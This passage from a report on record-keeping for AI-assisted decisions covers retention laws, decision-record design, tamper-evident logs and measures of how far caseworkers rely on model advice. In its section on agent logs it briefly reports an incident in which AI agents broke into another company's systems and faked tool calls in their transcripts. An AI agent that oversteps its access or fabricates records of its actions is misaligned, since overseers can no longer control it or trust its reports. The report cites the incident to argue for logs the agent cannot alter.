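California's rule, which has applied since 1 October 2025, comes closest to requiring a full decision record. The California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) states that employment records, including automated-decision data, must be kept for at least four years. National Law Review interprets automated-decision data as all data related to the automated system. For a hiring tool, that would include the applicant's score and the decision, although the rule does not require employers to link the two.

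Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* leaves more to the deployer's judgement. It requires "records reasonably necessary to demonstrate compliance", such as version identifiers, change logs and documentation of important measures to reduce risk. It doesn't mention individual recommendations or overrides. However, people who receive an unfavourable decision can ask for a human review where this is commercially reasonable, and the reviewer must not default to the system's output. A company would struggle to show that it met that requirement without records of its reviews.

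The law covers decisions about public benefits but excludes activities relating to fraud prevention technology, so a model that selected claims for fraud investigation might fall outside it. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), the law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it.

Colorado's two starting dates could also leave a gap. If a developer wrote the change notes for a new version in January 2027, it could discard them in January 2030. A company that used that version for a decision in December 2029 would have to keep its own records until December 2032. For almost three years, the company might have to explain a version whose developer no longer had the notes, unless it had saved a copy of them.

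The French and Korean rules serve other purposes. CNIL's guidance deals mainly with security logs, which help an organisation detect staff or outsiders who misuse personal data. It allows longer periods where a law requires them or the organisation can justify them, but it was not written for records of how officials used advice. South Korea's duty resembles Article 18. Operators must keep documents for five years on the measures they took to make the system safe and reliable, but these documents need not include any individual decisions.

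### Choosing a period

A deployer can work out its own period by adding three intervals:

**Retention period = time for the outcome to appear + time for the person to notice the harm + time allowed to complain or sue**

Nobody may know that a recommendation was wrong until the outcome appears, such as an unpaid loan, a cleared investigation or a missed diagnosis. The affected person then needs to learn of the harm and connect it to the decision. Good notices shorten this second interval. Colorado, for example, will require deployers to explain the system's role within 30 days of an unfavourable decision. A statute usually sets the third interval.

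California's four-year requirement fits this reasoning. Workers generally have three years to complain to the Civil Rights Department and another year to sue after it issues a right-to-sue notice. The US credit rule, Regulation B, also used to fit, because its 25 months was one month longer than the two years borrowers had to sue for discrimination. In 2010 Congress extended the time limit for suing to five years, but Regulation B still requires only 25 months, so a borrower can sue almost three years after the lender was free to discard the application.

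If the legal time limit runs from the decision rather than from the day the person discovered the harm, adding the first two intervals counts the same months twice. In that case, the deployer could keep records for legal claims only until the time limit expires. It should also base the period on slow cases, because one based on the typical claimant would be too short for everyone who took longer. A few extra weeks would allow for complaints that arrive on the last day.

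For some harms, the formula gives a retention period too long to be practical. A patient whose scan an AI system wrongly marks as clear may have no symptoms for years, and a rejected job applicant may never learn that the software misread their CV. The deployer then has to choose a cut-off and accept that some people will complain after the records are deleted, though the formula helps identify who they are likely to be.

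### A case in which six months is too short

Suppose a claimant tells the benefits office about her part-time earnings, but a fault in the data feed drops them before they reach the model. On 10 January 2028 the model recommends "pay", and a caseworker agrees. The tax authority's figures arrive 16 months later, on 10 May 2029, and show that the office paid her too much. Two months after that, on 10 July, she receives a demand for repayment. She has three months to appeal, until 10 October.

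The intervals add up to 21 months. If the office kept its logs for only six months, it could delete the entry on 10 July 2028, ten months before anyone knew about the overpayment and 15 months before the appeal deadline.

The missing entry could decide who has to pay, because some benefit systems restrict an office's power to reclaim money it overpaid by its own mistake. The claim form might still be in the claimant's file and prove that she declared her earnings, but it would not show that they were missing from the model's input or from the caseworker's screen. Without that information, the office might blame the caseworker for overlooking earnings that the screen never displayed, and fail to look for other claims with the same fault. A two-year retention period would cover the 21 months and allow for some delay.

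### Small numbers over short periods

Six months may also be too short to learn much about one caseworker. Each caseworker in the office makes 250 decisions in that time. If one of them overrides the model eight times, the override rate is 3.2%. The 95% confidence interval, a range of underlying rates reasonably compatible with the data, runs from about 1.6% to 6.2%, or from half the observed rate to nearly twice it.

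Over two years, the same rate would produce 32 overrides in 1,000 decisions, and the interval would narrow to about 2.3% to 4.5%. The interval narrows with the square root of the number of decisions, so four times as many decisions make it about half as wide.

Suppose a colleague overrides the model twice as often, in 16 of 250 decisions. A difference this large would arise by chance about 9% of the time if the two had the same underlying rate, so a manager should be slow to draw conclusions from it. After two years, with 32 and 64 overrides in 1,000 decisions each, a difference that large would arise by chance less than 0.1% of the time.

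The problem is worse for particular kinds of recommendation. Only about 50 of a caseworker's 250 decisions involve a recommendation to investigate. If four of the eight overrides fell in this group, the override rate would be 8%, with an interval of about 3% to 19%. The office's 20 caseworkers together make 5,000 decisions in six months, so an overall rate of 3.2% would have an interval of only about 2.7% to 3.7%. A short retention period mainly makes it harder to detect differences between individual caseworkers and between types of claim.

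These calculations assume that each caseworker's underlying rate stays the same and that one decision does not affect the next. These assumptions may not hold over two years, and an average could hide a sharp change after a model update. The office could use the dates and version numbers in the log to check each period separately.

Sample size alone doesn't justify keeping individual records. The office could count each caseworker's decisions and overrides every month, delete the records and add up the counts later, and the resulting interval would be the same. But it would have to know in advance which counts it wanted. If somebody asked a year later whether caseworkers overrode the model less often for disabled claimants, the office couldn't answer from monthly totals that did not separate those claims. It also couldn't match decisions to outcomes that arrived after it had deleted the records,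 such as the tax figures in the example above, so it would never learn which overrides were right.

### Keeping different parts for different periods

An office doesn't have to keep everything for as long as its most durable record. Under tiered retention, it deletes the bulkiest and most revealing material first, keeps a smaller record of each decision for longer, and keeps totals longest. The benefits office might use these periods:

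| Tier | Contents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Full inputs | All the claim data sent to the model, supporting documents and a copy of the caseworker's screen | 9 months |
| Core decision record | Recommendation, final decision, dates, model version, caseworker, reasons and the main facts behind the recommendation | 2 years |
| Totals | Monthly counts of recommendations, decisions and overrides, by model version | 10 years |

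A nine-month retention period would be long enough for an appeal that arrived after eight months. Keeping the core record for two years would cover the overpayment dispute if the record included the earnings figure the model received. Keeping the totals for ten years would let a researcher compare them with the provider's technical documentation for roughly as long as Article 18 requires the provider to keep it.

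The AI Act does not mention tiered retention periods, but it does not prohibit them. If the full inputs are part of the automatically generated log, they must be kept for at least six months and for a period that suits the system's purpose. An office that deleted them after nine months would therefore need a reason besides saving space.

The hardest choice is which facts to put in the core record, because nobody knows which inputs will matter. If the model began to misread dates of birth and the core record omitted them, investigators could identify the affected claims for only nine months. The office could reduce this risk by including every input that had a large effect on the recommendation and noting any blank fields. It could also keep the full inputs from a small random sample of claims for two years, which would help investigators recognise a fault even if they could no longer find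 everyone it had harmed.

### Suspending deletion during a dispute

When an office receives an appeal, a complaint or a request from an authority, it has to suspend scheduled deletion of the relevant records, which lawyers call a legal hold. The office marks these records so that the automatic deletion program skips them. The retention period therefore needs to last only until the complaint arrives, because the hold covers the months or years it takes to resolve.

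Some of the laws in the table extend the retention period when there is an investigation or complaint. A lender that knows it is under investigation for breaching the credit rules must keep the relevant records until the matter ends, even if the usual 25 months have passed. California imposes a similar duty on employers that learn of a discrimination complaint. In US federal lawsuits, courts can impose penalties on a party that loses electronic information it should have preserved, if it failed to take reasonable steps to keep the information and cannot replace it.

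Articles 19 and 26(6) of the AI Act do not expressly provide for holds on deletion. Under Article 21(2), an authority can demand access to the logs that a provider controls, but the provider may already have lawfully deleted them. Under the GDPR, a person who needs their data for a legal claim can ask an organisation that no longer needs the data to restrict its use instead of deleting it. But someone who does not yet know they were harmed cannot make this request, so the right does not replace an adequate retention period.

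In the overpayment case, the office should preserve the claimant's record. It should also keep the details of the model version, the data feed's error messages and the records of other claims from the same days, because these could show that the fault affected other claims too. If the provider held some of these logs, the office would have to tell it about the appeal immediately, since the provider's own deletion program would otherwise keep running. The office should begin the hold on the day the appeal arrives, before anyone has assessed it, because the program could delete the evidence if the letter waited three weeks in an inbox.

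A hold should end once the appeal is over and no further challenge is possible. The office should then return the records to the normal schedule and delete those whose retention period has expired. Otherwise, it would keep the records of every disputed claim permanently, even when the claimant had won.

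## Building a record that links advice to decision

Claim 28-04417 reaches the benefits office in March 2028, and the model recommends investigating it. The caseworker had intended to pay, but she changes her mind when she sees the recommendation. Five months later, an investigator finds that the claim was correct. The office can reconstruct these events only if its software recorded each step as it happened and stored all the records under the same case number.

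### One claim, field by field

The table shows the decision record for this claim. For each field, the last column gives the question the office could not answer without it.

| Field | Entry for this claim | Question that depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Case number | 28-04417, in both the model's log and the payment software | Which decision followed which recommendation? |
| Times | Scored 09:12; file opened 10:31; first judgement 10:38; advice shown 10:38; decision 10:40 | Did the caseworker assess the claim before seeing the advice, and for how long? |
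| Model version | 3.2 | Which other claims did a faulty update affect? |
| Inputs | Reference to a stored copy of the data sent to the model | Did the model receive wrong or incomplete data? |
| Score and threshold | 0.64; "investigate" from 0.60 upwards | Was the claim borderline? |
| Screen | "Investigate: rent has risen"; no score shown | What did the caseworker know about the advice? |
| First judgement | Pay | Did the advice change her mind? |
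| Final decision | Investigate | Did she follow the advice? |
| Reason code | "Advice raised a point I had missed" | What grounds did she give? |
| Reviewer | C-14, a pseudonymous number | Does a pattern come from one caseworker or the whole office? |
| Later outcome | 22 August: claim correct in full | Was the advice right? |

The record shows that the caseworker's judgement was correct before she saw the advice and wrong afterwards. If the record left out her first judgement, the claim would look the same as one where she had suspected the claimant from the start.

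A log needs a separate timestamp for each step. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska describe software that Polish job centres introduced in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could get. Counsellors interviewed each person and filled in 16 of the 24 answers themselves. Official statistics showed that 69% of interviews in 2015 took no more than four minutes, or about 15 seconds per question, which suggests that counsellors never asked some of the questions. If the system had recorded only when each interview ended, nobody could have calculated how long the interviews took.

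The record should include the threshold alongside the score because organisations change their thresholds. In *Loan Officer Incentives and the Limits of Hard Information*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2013) studied a large European bank that rated loan applicants from 1 (best) to 24. The bank accepted ratings up to 14 until the end of 2008, but only up to 11 from 1 January 2009. An applicant rated 12 would have qualified on 31 December and failed the next day, with the same finances and the same model.

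A reference to the inputs must lead to a copy that nobody can change. If it led to the claimant's live file, an investigator would find the claimant's current rent instead of the figure the model used in March. *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to Article 12 of the AI Act, also recommends identifiers for the datasets used to train the model, so that investigators can trace a fault back to them.

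The outcome arrives months after the rest of the record, so the software should add it as a new entry under the same case number, without changing the March entries. The office could start from the sample data structure that VDE describes in the draft international standard, then check whether it includes the information needed to answer the questions in the table.

### Asking for a judgement before showing the advice

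The software captures a first judgement by hiding the recommendation until the caseworker has entered a provisional decision. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) calls this a human-first workflow; in an AI-first workflow, the recommendation appears at the start. Researchers often use the human-first design to study reliance. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), participants made a prediction, saw the AI's advice and then made a final prediction, rating their confidence both times. Confidence ratings could also show the benefits office when a caseworker kept the same answer but became much surer of it after seeing a matching recommendation.

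Recording a person's judgement before they see the AI's advice can reveal errors that would otherwise look like ordinary mistakes. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task with an AI's estimates after a two-week break. In about 7% of cases, an expert who had been right alone accepted a wrong estimate from the AI. The break made it harder for experts to repeat their first answers from memory. But some might have changed their estimates even without the AI, so the 7% may include ordinary inconsistency.

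The AI's estimate influenced the final answer nearly as much as the expert's own first estimate did. An office that sets payment amounts should therefore record the first judgement as an amount. If a caseworker first chooses 400, sees a recommendation of 600 and settles on 500, a simple count records an override, although the advice moved her halfway.

Asking people for their first judgement just before they see the advice avoids the two-week gap, but it can change their final decision. In *Who Goes First?*, Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022) asked 19 veterinary radiologists to check 40 X-rays of dogs for 33 possible findings. Eleven saw the AI's answers with the image, while eight had to record their own diagnoses first.

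When the AI flagged a finding, radiologists who saw its answers from the start reported the finding 71% of the time, against 65% for those who answered before seeing them. On the findings where experts were least likely to disagree, those who answered first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% against 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% against 96%). Both groups averaged about 190 seconds per image, though individual times varied widely. With only 19 participants, these differences are uncertain.

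The eight radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's answers changed only 70 of their 10,560 diagnoses afterwards. Where they had disagreed with the AI, they revised their diagnosis about 5% of the time. They may have found the advice unconvincing or been reluctant to abandon an answer they had already entered. A log that records first judgements therefore shows how people use advice after committing to an answer, and the same people might rely on it more if they saw it immediately.

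The benefits office could measure this effect by asking for first judgements on a random 10% of claims and comparing the final decisions on those 1,000 claims with decisions on the other 9,000. Each caseworker would give only about 50 first judgements a year, about ten of them on claims with an "investigate" recommendation, which is too few to assess individual caseworkers.

Staff may dislike the extra step even if it helps them. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that designs that forced people to think reduced over-reliance more than explanations of the AI's advice did. It also found that people tended to trust and like a design less when they performed better with it. The benefits were greatest for people who enjoy demanding thought, so the extra step might be least useful for the caseworkers who need it most.

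The form should also include an "undecided" option, and the office needs to offer it before the advice appears, while people are still willing to use it. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants with no money at stake suspended judgement 35% of the time without AI advice, but only 1% of the time with it. When money was at stake, the rate with advice was still only 7%. Without the option, a caseworker with no opinion has to guess. If she then drops her guess for the AI's recommendation, the log records a change of mind. This inflates the switch rate, which is the share of initial disagreements in which people move to the recommendation.

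### Requiring an active choice

Software can record a decision that nobody made. If "accept recommendation" is already selected when the caseworker opens a claim, or the system accepts the recommendation after two days of inactivity, the log may contain the same entry as it would after a careful review.

The radiologists' form had a similar weakness. It started with every finding marked as absent, which was convenient because 93% of the findings were absent. However, a final "no" could mean that the radiologist had ruled the finding out or had never considered it. A blank form would have distinguished the two cases, but it would have required 33 clicks per image. In the benefits office, a blank form requires one click per claim. The log should also have separate codes for decisions made by timeout and for claims approved in a batch.

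Accepting a recommendation and overriding it should take about the same effort. In the Polish job centres, counsellors who wanted to change a profile were supposed to type a justification, and they saw a warning that the system registered all changes. They changed fewer than 1% of profiles. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska attribute this partly to the time writing a justification took and the possibility of ministerial scrutiny, so the low figure does not show that counsellors agreed with the software. The benefits office can reduce this problem by asking caseworkers to choose a reason code from similar lists whether they accept or override the recommendation.

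### Detecting hidden overrides

A caseworker who disagrees with the model can override it openly or change the inputs until it gives the answer she wants. If she changes the inputs, her final decision matches the final recommendation, so the claim counts as agreement in the override rate.

Loan officers at the bank that Berg and colleagues studied could not override an automatic rejection, but they could change an applicant's details and request another rating. They had a strong reason to do so, because they could earn a bonus of up to 25% of their fixed salary, which depended on the volume and terms of their loans but not on whether borrowers repaid.

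Between May 2008 and June 2010, officers requested 442,255 ratings for 242,011 applications. The bank's official systems kept only the last rating for each application. One rarely used risk management system kept them all, but most officers did not know this. The share of applications below the required standard was 13% in the official records and 20% across all the ratings.

In one case from May 2009, a customer wanted to borrow €4,000. The officer entered a monthly income of €1,900 and debts of €23,000, and the system returned a rating of 12, one step short of the required 11. The officer then raised the income to €1,950 and cut the debts to €10,000, which produced a rating of 11. Next, the officer rejected the application manually and entered debts of €19,000, but the rating fell short again. Finally, the officer changed the debts back to €10,000 and issued the loan. The official record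 contained only the last version, so it didn't show that the officer and the system had disagreed.

An officer may have rated an application a second time to correct a typing error or include a new payslip. But the number of ratings per application jumped at the cut-off, and when the bank moved the cut-off, the jump moved with it. Honest corrections would not be expected to follow that pattern. Loans whose applications had more ratings also defaulted more often. An increase of one standard deviation in the number of ratings went with a 10–15% rise in the default rate, after allowing for differences between loans, customers and officers. Defaults were also more common when officers spent less time on each rating.

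*Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates* (Berg, Puri and Rocholl, 2020), the later journal version, estimates that these incentives reduced the bank's return on equity by 1.5 percentage points. It recommends that banks either remove the incentive to manipulate or build reliable ways to detect manipulation.

The benefits office could detect many hidden overrides by keeping every run of the model. For each run, the log would record who changed which field, the old and new values, the time and any supporting document. The office could then compare the first recommendation with the final decision. It should look most closely at edits that move a claim across the threshold within minutes and without new evidence, especially if they reverse an earlier correction.

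Australia's health department has adopted part of this approach for the tool that assesses how much home support older people need. The department does not let assessors override the tool's result. The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing* reports that, under a change planned for 29 June 2026, officials who make the final decision would be able to send an assessment back for corrections and see both the original and the revised result. This would show the effect of each edit, but an assessor who simply disagrees with the tool would still have to present the disagreement as a data correction. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions* reports that the Commonwealth Ombudsman has called for a change in the law to allow overrides.

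A complete history of runs still omits choices that staff make before the first run. The Polish questionnaire asked what made it hard for a person to find work, but homelessness was not among the answers. Some counsellors selected "too much competition" or "health restrictions" for homeless people instead. One strategy was to ensure that a homeless person ended up in the lowest profile, whatever the automatic score. An auditor would need the person's own words or a second interview with them to discover this.

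### Records for language models and agents

The benefits model is a fixed scoring program, so the same version should return the same score for the same inputs, and the office can rerun an old claim to check the record. A language model, which generates text, may answer the same request differently each time. An agent is a language model that can also act through tools, for example by searching a database, and its route to an answer may vary too. The office therefore has to store what happened during the original run:

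- the full prompt, including standing instructions that the caseworker never sees
- the passages retrieved from policy manuals or the claimant's file, with the version of each document
- every tool call, with the request sent and the result returned
- the model requested, the model that actually answered, and its settings
- the complete output, and the part that appeared on the caseworker's screen

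Suppose an agent searches the tax authority's database for a claimant's earnings, but the connection fails. The agent then writes "no earnings found" and recommends "pay". A reviewer can tell a failed search from a claimant with no earnings only by checking the result of the tool call.

Kainan and Hershman, whose signed records for AI agents were discussed earlier, cover most of these items in a log of each agent session. They link the sessions to their final result, which is a code change in software and would be the claim decision at the benefits office. However, their format does not require the log to name the language model, which the office would need to know when investigating a fault. Both work for the software company JFrog, and they do not report results from a working system.

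The software that runs the tools should write these entries, and the agent should not be able to alter them. Kainan and Hershman cite an independent review of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The review found faked tool calls in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. An investigator who relied on the agents' own text could have believed those calls were real.

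If another company runs the language model, some information may never reach the office. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* describes how a company that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can struggle to get the technical details it needs to show that it complies with the law. The office can still record everything it sends and receives, but it may not know if the supplier changes the model without changing its name.

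The record should also include any explanation the language model gives, because it may have influenced the caseworker. But the explanation does not establish what caused the recommendation. The model generates both as text, and the explanation may not describe the computation behind the answer. The same applies to chain of thought, the intermediate reasoning that some models write before answering, which Kainan and Hershman include in their logs.

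Suppose the model writes that it recommended "investigate" because the rent had risen. To test this, the office could run the claim 20 times with the rent increase and 20 times without it. If the model recommended "investigate" 17 times with the increase and 16 times without it, the increase probably made little difference. If it did so only four times without the increase, the explanation would be much more credible. The test needs the original prompt, documents and model version, and the supplier may have withdrawn that version by the time somebody appeals. The test can also miss the effect of the rent increase if another document in the file mentions the increase.

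### Making changes detectable

All these records are of little use in a dispute if somebody can rewrite them unnoticed. A hash chain makes changes detectable by linking each entry to the one before it. It relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, and with a good function, nobody can feasibly find a different text that gives the same one. Each entry's fingerprint depends on its own content and on the previous fingerprint:

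**Fingerprint of entry *n* = hash(content of entry *n*, fingerprint of entry *n* − 1)**

In a toy version, a small number represents each entry's content. The entry's fingerprint is the last three digits of the sum of that number and seven times the previous fingerprint. The first entry has no predecessor, so the calculation uses zero for the previous fingerprint.

| Entry | Content | Number | Calculation | Fingerprint |
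|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First judgement: pay | 412 | 412 + 7 × 0 = 412 | 412 |
| 2 | Advice shown: investigate | 538 | 538 + 7 × 412 = 3,422 | 422 |
| 3 | Final decision: investigate | 265 | 265 + 7 × 422 = 3,219 | 219 |

Suppose a manager wants to hide that the advice changed the caseworker's mind. He changes the first judgement to "investigate", whose number is 419. Anyone who repeats the calculation now gets 419 for the first entry, but the stored fingerprint is still 412, so the change is obvious. If he replaces that fingerprint too, the second entry's fingerprint should be 471 instead of 422. To hide the change completely, he has to recalculate every later fingerprint, and the last one becomes 562.

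The chain is then consistent again, and only someone who had kept the original last fingerprint, 219, could tell that it had changed. The office should therefore send its latest fingerprint to an outside body every day. The manager could still alter an entry before that day's fingerprint was sent, but any later change would create a mismatch. Real systems use much stronger functions. This one is simple enough that a person could find other content with the same fingerprint.

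*Right to History* (Zhang, 2026) uses a related structure called a Merkle tree. The tree combines fingerprints in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until a single fingerprint covers the whole log. Checking one entry in a hash chain requires working through the chain, but checking one in a tree takes only one extra fingerprint per level. For 10,000 entries, that is 14 fingerprints of 32 bytes each, or 448 bytes. If the benefits office stored one entry for each of its annual claims, a claimant could check that her entry was in the log without seeing anyone else's.

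An organisation that uses a tree still needs an outside copy. Zhang acknowledges that a person with full control of the computer could stop the program, edit the stored data and rebuild the tree. An organisation could also show different versions of the log to different people, who would discover this only by comparing fingerprints.

Both structures must allow for planned deletion. If the office puts a fingerprint of the full inputs in the chain, rather than the inputs themselves, it can delete the inputs after nine months and still check the remaining entries.

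Neither structure can prove that the log is complete. If the software never records that a caseworker opened a file, the remaining entries still form a valid chain. Somebody could also delete the newest entries, and the shorter chain would pass every check unless an outsider held a fingerprint that covered the deleted entries. The office can find some gaps by comparing the log with another system. If the payment software contains 10,000 decisions but the log has records for only 9,940, 60 are missing. Better still, the payment software could refuse any decision that lacks a record, much as Kainan and Hershman would block a software release whose record is missing or fails verification. This would not reveal an unrecorded conversation in which a manager told the caseworker what to decide.

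A valid chain also does not show that its entries are true. If the bank had stored its ratings in a hash chain, the chain would have protected the false debt figure of €10,000 as securely as the original €23,000.

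## Measuring whether people follow recommendations

An office can calculate its override rate from any log that links recommendations to final decisions. The rate is useful for spotting changes, but it is a poor measure of how far people rely on the system. To measure reliance, the office also needs a record of what people judged before they saw the recommendation. To find out whether that reliance is justified, it needs the correct answers as well.

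### Splitting the override rate by direction

**Override rate = overrides ÷ all cases in which the system gave a recommendation**

In the benefits office, caseworkers override 300 recommendations in a year, or 3% of the total. That figure hides a large difference between the two kinds of recommendation:

| Recommendation | Claims | Overrides | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigate | 2,000 | 240 | 12% |
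| Pay | 8,000 | 60 | 0.75% |
| All | 10,000 | 300 | 3% |

Caseworkers are 16 times as likely to override a recommendation to investigate as a recommendation to pay. Because of these overrides, 240 claimants avoid an investigation that the model recommended, and 60 are investigated even though the model recommended paying them.

The low override rate for "pay" is reassuring only if these recommendations are nearly always right. If 5% of them were wrong, that would be 400 claims, and the caseworkers' 60 overrides would have corrected at most 15% of the errors.

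The overall override rate can also change even if caseworkers behave the same way. If the model marked 3,000 claims "investigate" instead of 2,000, and caseworkers kept overriding each kind of recommendation at the same rate, the overall rate would rise from 3% to about 4.1%. A manager who saw only the overall rate might wrongly conclude that staff had become more sceptical.

### Why agreement is not reliance

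Imagine two other offices, each of which receives 1,000 recommendations and overrides 50. Both ask caseworkers for a first judgement before showing the advice.

| | Northern office | Southern office |
|---|---|---|
| First judgement differed from the recommendation | 60 | 300 |
| Caseworker then switched to the recommendation | 10 | 250 |
| Overrides | 50 | 50 |
| Override rate | 5% | 5% |
| Switch rate | 17% | 83% |

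**Switch rate = cases in which the person moved to the recommendation ÷ cases in which the first judgement differed from it**

Staff in the northern office mostly agree with the model before they see its advice, and when they disagree, they usually keep their own answer. In the southern office, the model's advice changes a quarter of all decisions. The two offices have the same override rate because it depends on both how often staff disagree with the model at first and how often they then switch to its answer.

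This example assumes that nobody who first agreed with the recommendation later overrides it. If 20 of the southern office's overrides came from caseworkers who had first agreed, only 30 of the 300 who disagreed would have kept their first answer, and the switch rate would be 90%.

Published switching figures are not always comparable. Raees and Papangelis define the "switch fraction" as the percentage of decisions that people change after seeing the advice. It would be 1% in the northern office and 25% in the southern one if calculated over all decisions. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) counts only cases of initial disagreement, as the formula above does, and reports that participants switched in 42.9% of them.

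A high switch rate is not necessarily a problem. The southern office might employ trainees who are right to defer to a good model.

### When the right answer is known

**Over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations**

**Under-reliance rate = right recommendations overridden ÷ all right recommendations**

Dividing by all recommendations instead of only the wrong ones can make over-reliance look negligible. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which pathologists worked with and without an AI system. Under the paper's strict definition, adopting a wrong prediction caused harm in 12 of 5,264 observations, or 0.2%. But the system was wrong in only 120 observations, so harm occurred in 10% of the cases where it was possible.

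Now suppose the benefits office collects first judgements on 1,000 claims, and a panel of senior staff later establishes the right answer to each. (Offices often never learn the right answer, especially for claims they paid without investigating.) The results might look like this:

| Recommendation | First judgement | Final decision | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 780 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | 90 |
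| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 30 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 24 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | 36 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 40 |

The model was wrong on 100 claims, and caseworkers followed it on 76 of them, so the over-reliance rate is 76%. They overrode 30 of its 900 correct recommendations, an under-reliance rate of 3.3%.

However, in 40 of those 76 claims the caseworker had already reached the same wrong answer alone. The model may have made her more confident, but it did not change her decisions.

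### Schemmer's two measures

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, exclude every case in which the first judgement and the advice agree, because agreement does not prove reliance. They also see an ethical difference between a person whom the AI talked out of a right answer and one who would have been wrong anyway. Their two measures cover the remaining cases:

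**Relative AI reliance = wrong first judgements corrected by following right advice ÷ all wrong first judgements that met right advice**

**Relative self-reliance = right first judgements kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first judgements that met wrong advice**

In the benefits office, relative AI reliance is 90 out of 120, or 75%. Relative self-reliance is 24 out of 60, or 40%. To calculate these rates, the office needs each claim's first judgement, recommendation, final decision and right answer.

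Both measures would ideally be 100%, but neither is very informative alone. A caseworker who always switched would score 100% on AI reliance and 0% on self-reliance, while one who never switched would score the reverse. A simple check is to compare how often people switch to right advice and to wrong advice. The benefits office's figures are 75% and 60%, so its caseworkers are only slightly able to tell good advice from bad.

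The same check casts doubt on part of Schemmer and colleagues' own experiment. They asked 200 people to judge whether 16 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, first alone and then with an AI's advice, which was right for half the reviews. One group also saw which words had influenced the AI. Relative AI reliance was 29.6% without these explanations and 38.9% with them, while relative self-reliance hardly differed (71.9% and 69.5%).

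People without explanations were probably just reluctant to change their answers. They switched to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they switched to right advice, even though their unaided accuracy was only 55.5%, barely better than guessing. Schemmer and colleagues instead interpret the 71.9% as a sign that these people could recognise wrong advice. The explanations widened the gap between switching to right and wrong advice from 1.5 to 8.3 percentage points, which is a more convincing sign of better judgement.

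Explanations do not always have this effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without written explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

### A decision-theoretic alternative

*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the usual definitions of over-reliance and under-reliance can contradict each other. In the 1,000 claims above, for example, caseworkers with the model's advice got 894 right, while the model alone would have got 900 right, which suggests they should have followed it more. But 76 of their 106 errors came from following wrong advice, which suggests they should have followed it less.

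Guo and colleagues separate how often people follow the AI from whether they follow it in the right cases. They compare the real decision-maker with an ideal one who sees the same case facts, first judgement and recommendation, and always chooses the answer with the better expected result.

In the benefits office, caseworkers and the model disagreed on 180 claims. Suppose the model used out-of-date earnings for 60 of them. On those, the caseworker was right 45 times and the model 15 times. On the other 120, the model was right 105 times and the caseworker 15 times. The ideal decision-maker would follow the caseworker on the 60 claims with out-of-date earnings and the model on the other 120.

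| Way of deciding | Right decisions out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Caseworkers alone | 840 |
| Caseworkers with the model's advice | 894 |
| Model alone | 900 |
| Ideal decision-maker who must switch as often as the caseworkers do | 927 |
| Ideal decision-maker | 930 |

The ideal switch rate is 67% (120 of 180), and the caseworkers' actual rate is 70% (126 of 180), so by this definition they over-rely on the model slightly. An ideal decision-maker who had to follow the model on six more claims would get three fewer claims right.

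The caseworkers fall 36 right answers short of the ideal. Three of the missing answers are what Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, which comes from following the model too often or too rarely. The other 33 are discrimination loss, which comes from following it on the wrong claims. Telling staff to trust the model less would therefore achieve very little, but showing them the date of the earnings data might help a lot.

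Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission questions with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations had failed to improve results because they caused over-reliance. Guo and colleagues confirmed that participants followed the AI too often, but found that this lowered their performance only slightly. Most of the loss came from accepting the AI's advice on the wrong questions.

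This method needs more data than Schemmer's. The office must record the facts available to the caseworker and put a value on each kind of error, since delaying an honest claimant's money may be worse than paying money the office does not owe. The office also needs enough similar claims to estimate whether the caseworker or the AI is more likely to be right. If every claim is unique, the calculation can only give a range for the ideal score. With 180 disagreements, the benefits office could compare a few broad groups at most, so Schemmer's measures are more practical for routine use.

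### Experiments with language models

Advice from a language model often comes with fluent reasons and citations, which can make a wrong answer look well supported. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested this with 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone, then saw answers from a language model that searches medical texts and cites passages from them. The physicians judged whether each passage supported the model's answer before giving their final answers.

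Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Relative AI reliance was 64.3% and relative self-reliance 64.6%, so they switched to right advice much more often than to wrong advice. But the results depended heavily on whether they thought that at least one citation supported the answer:

| | Citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected a wrong answer after right advice | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
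| Kept a right answer despite wrong advice | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

Physicians switched answers more often when a citation seemed to them to support the advice, whether the advice was right or wrong. This doesn't prove that citations caused the switching, because physicians who already found the advice persuasive may have judged its citations more generously. The study had no group without citations, and only 48 decisions involved a right first answer followed by wrong advice.

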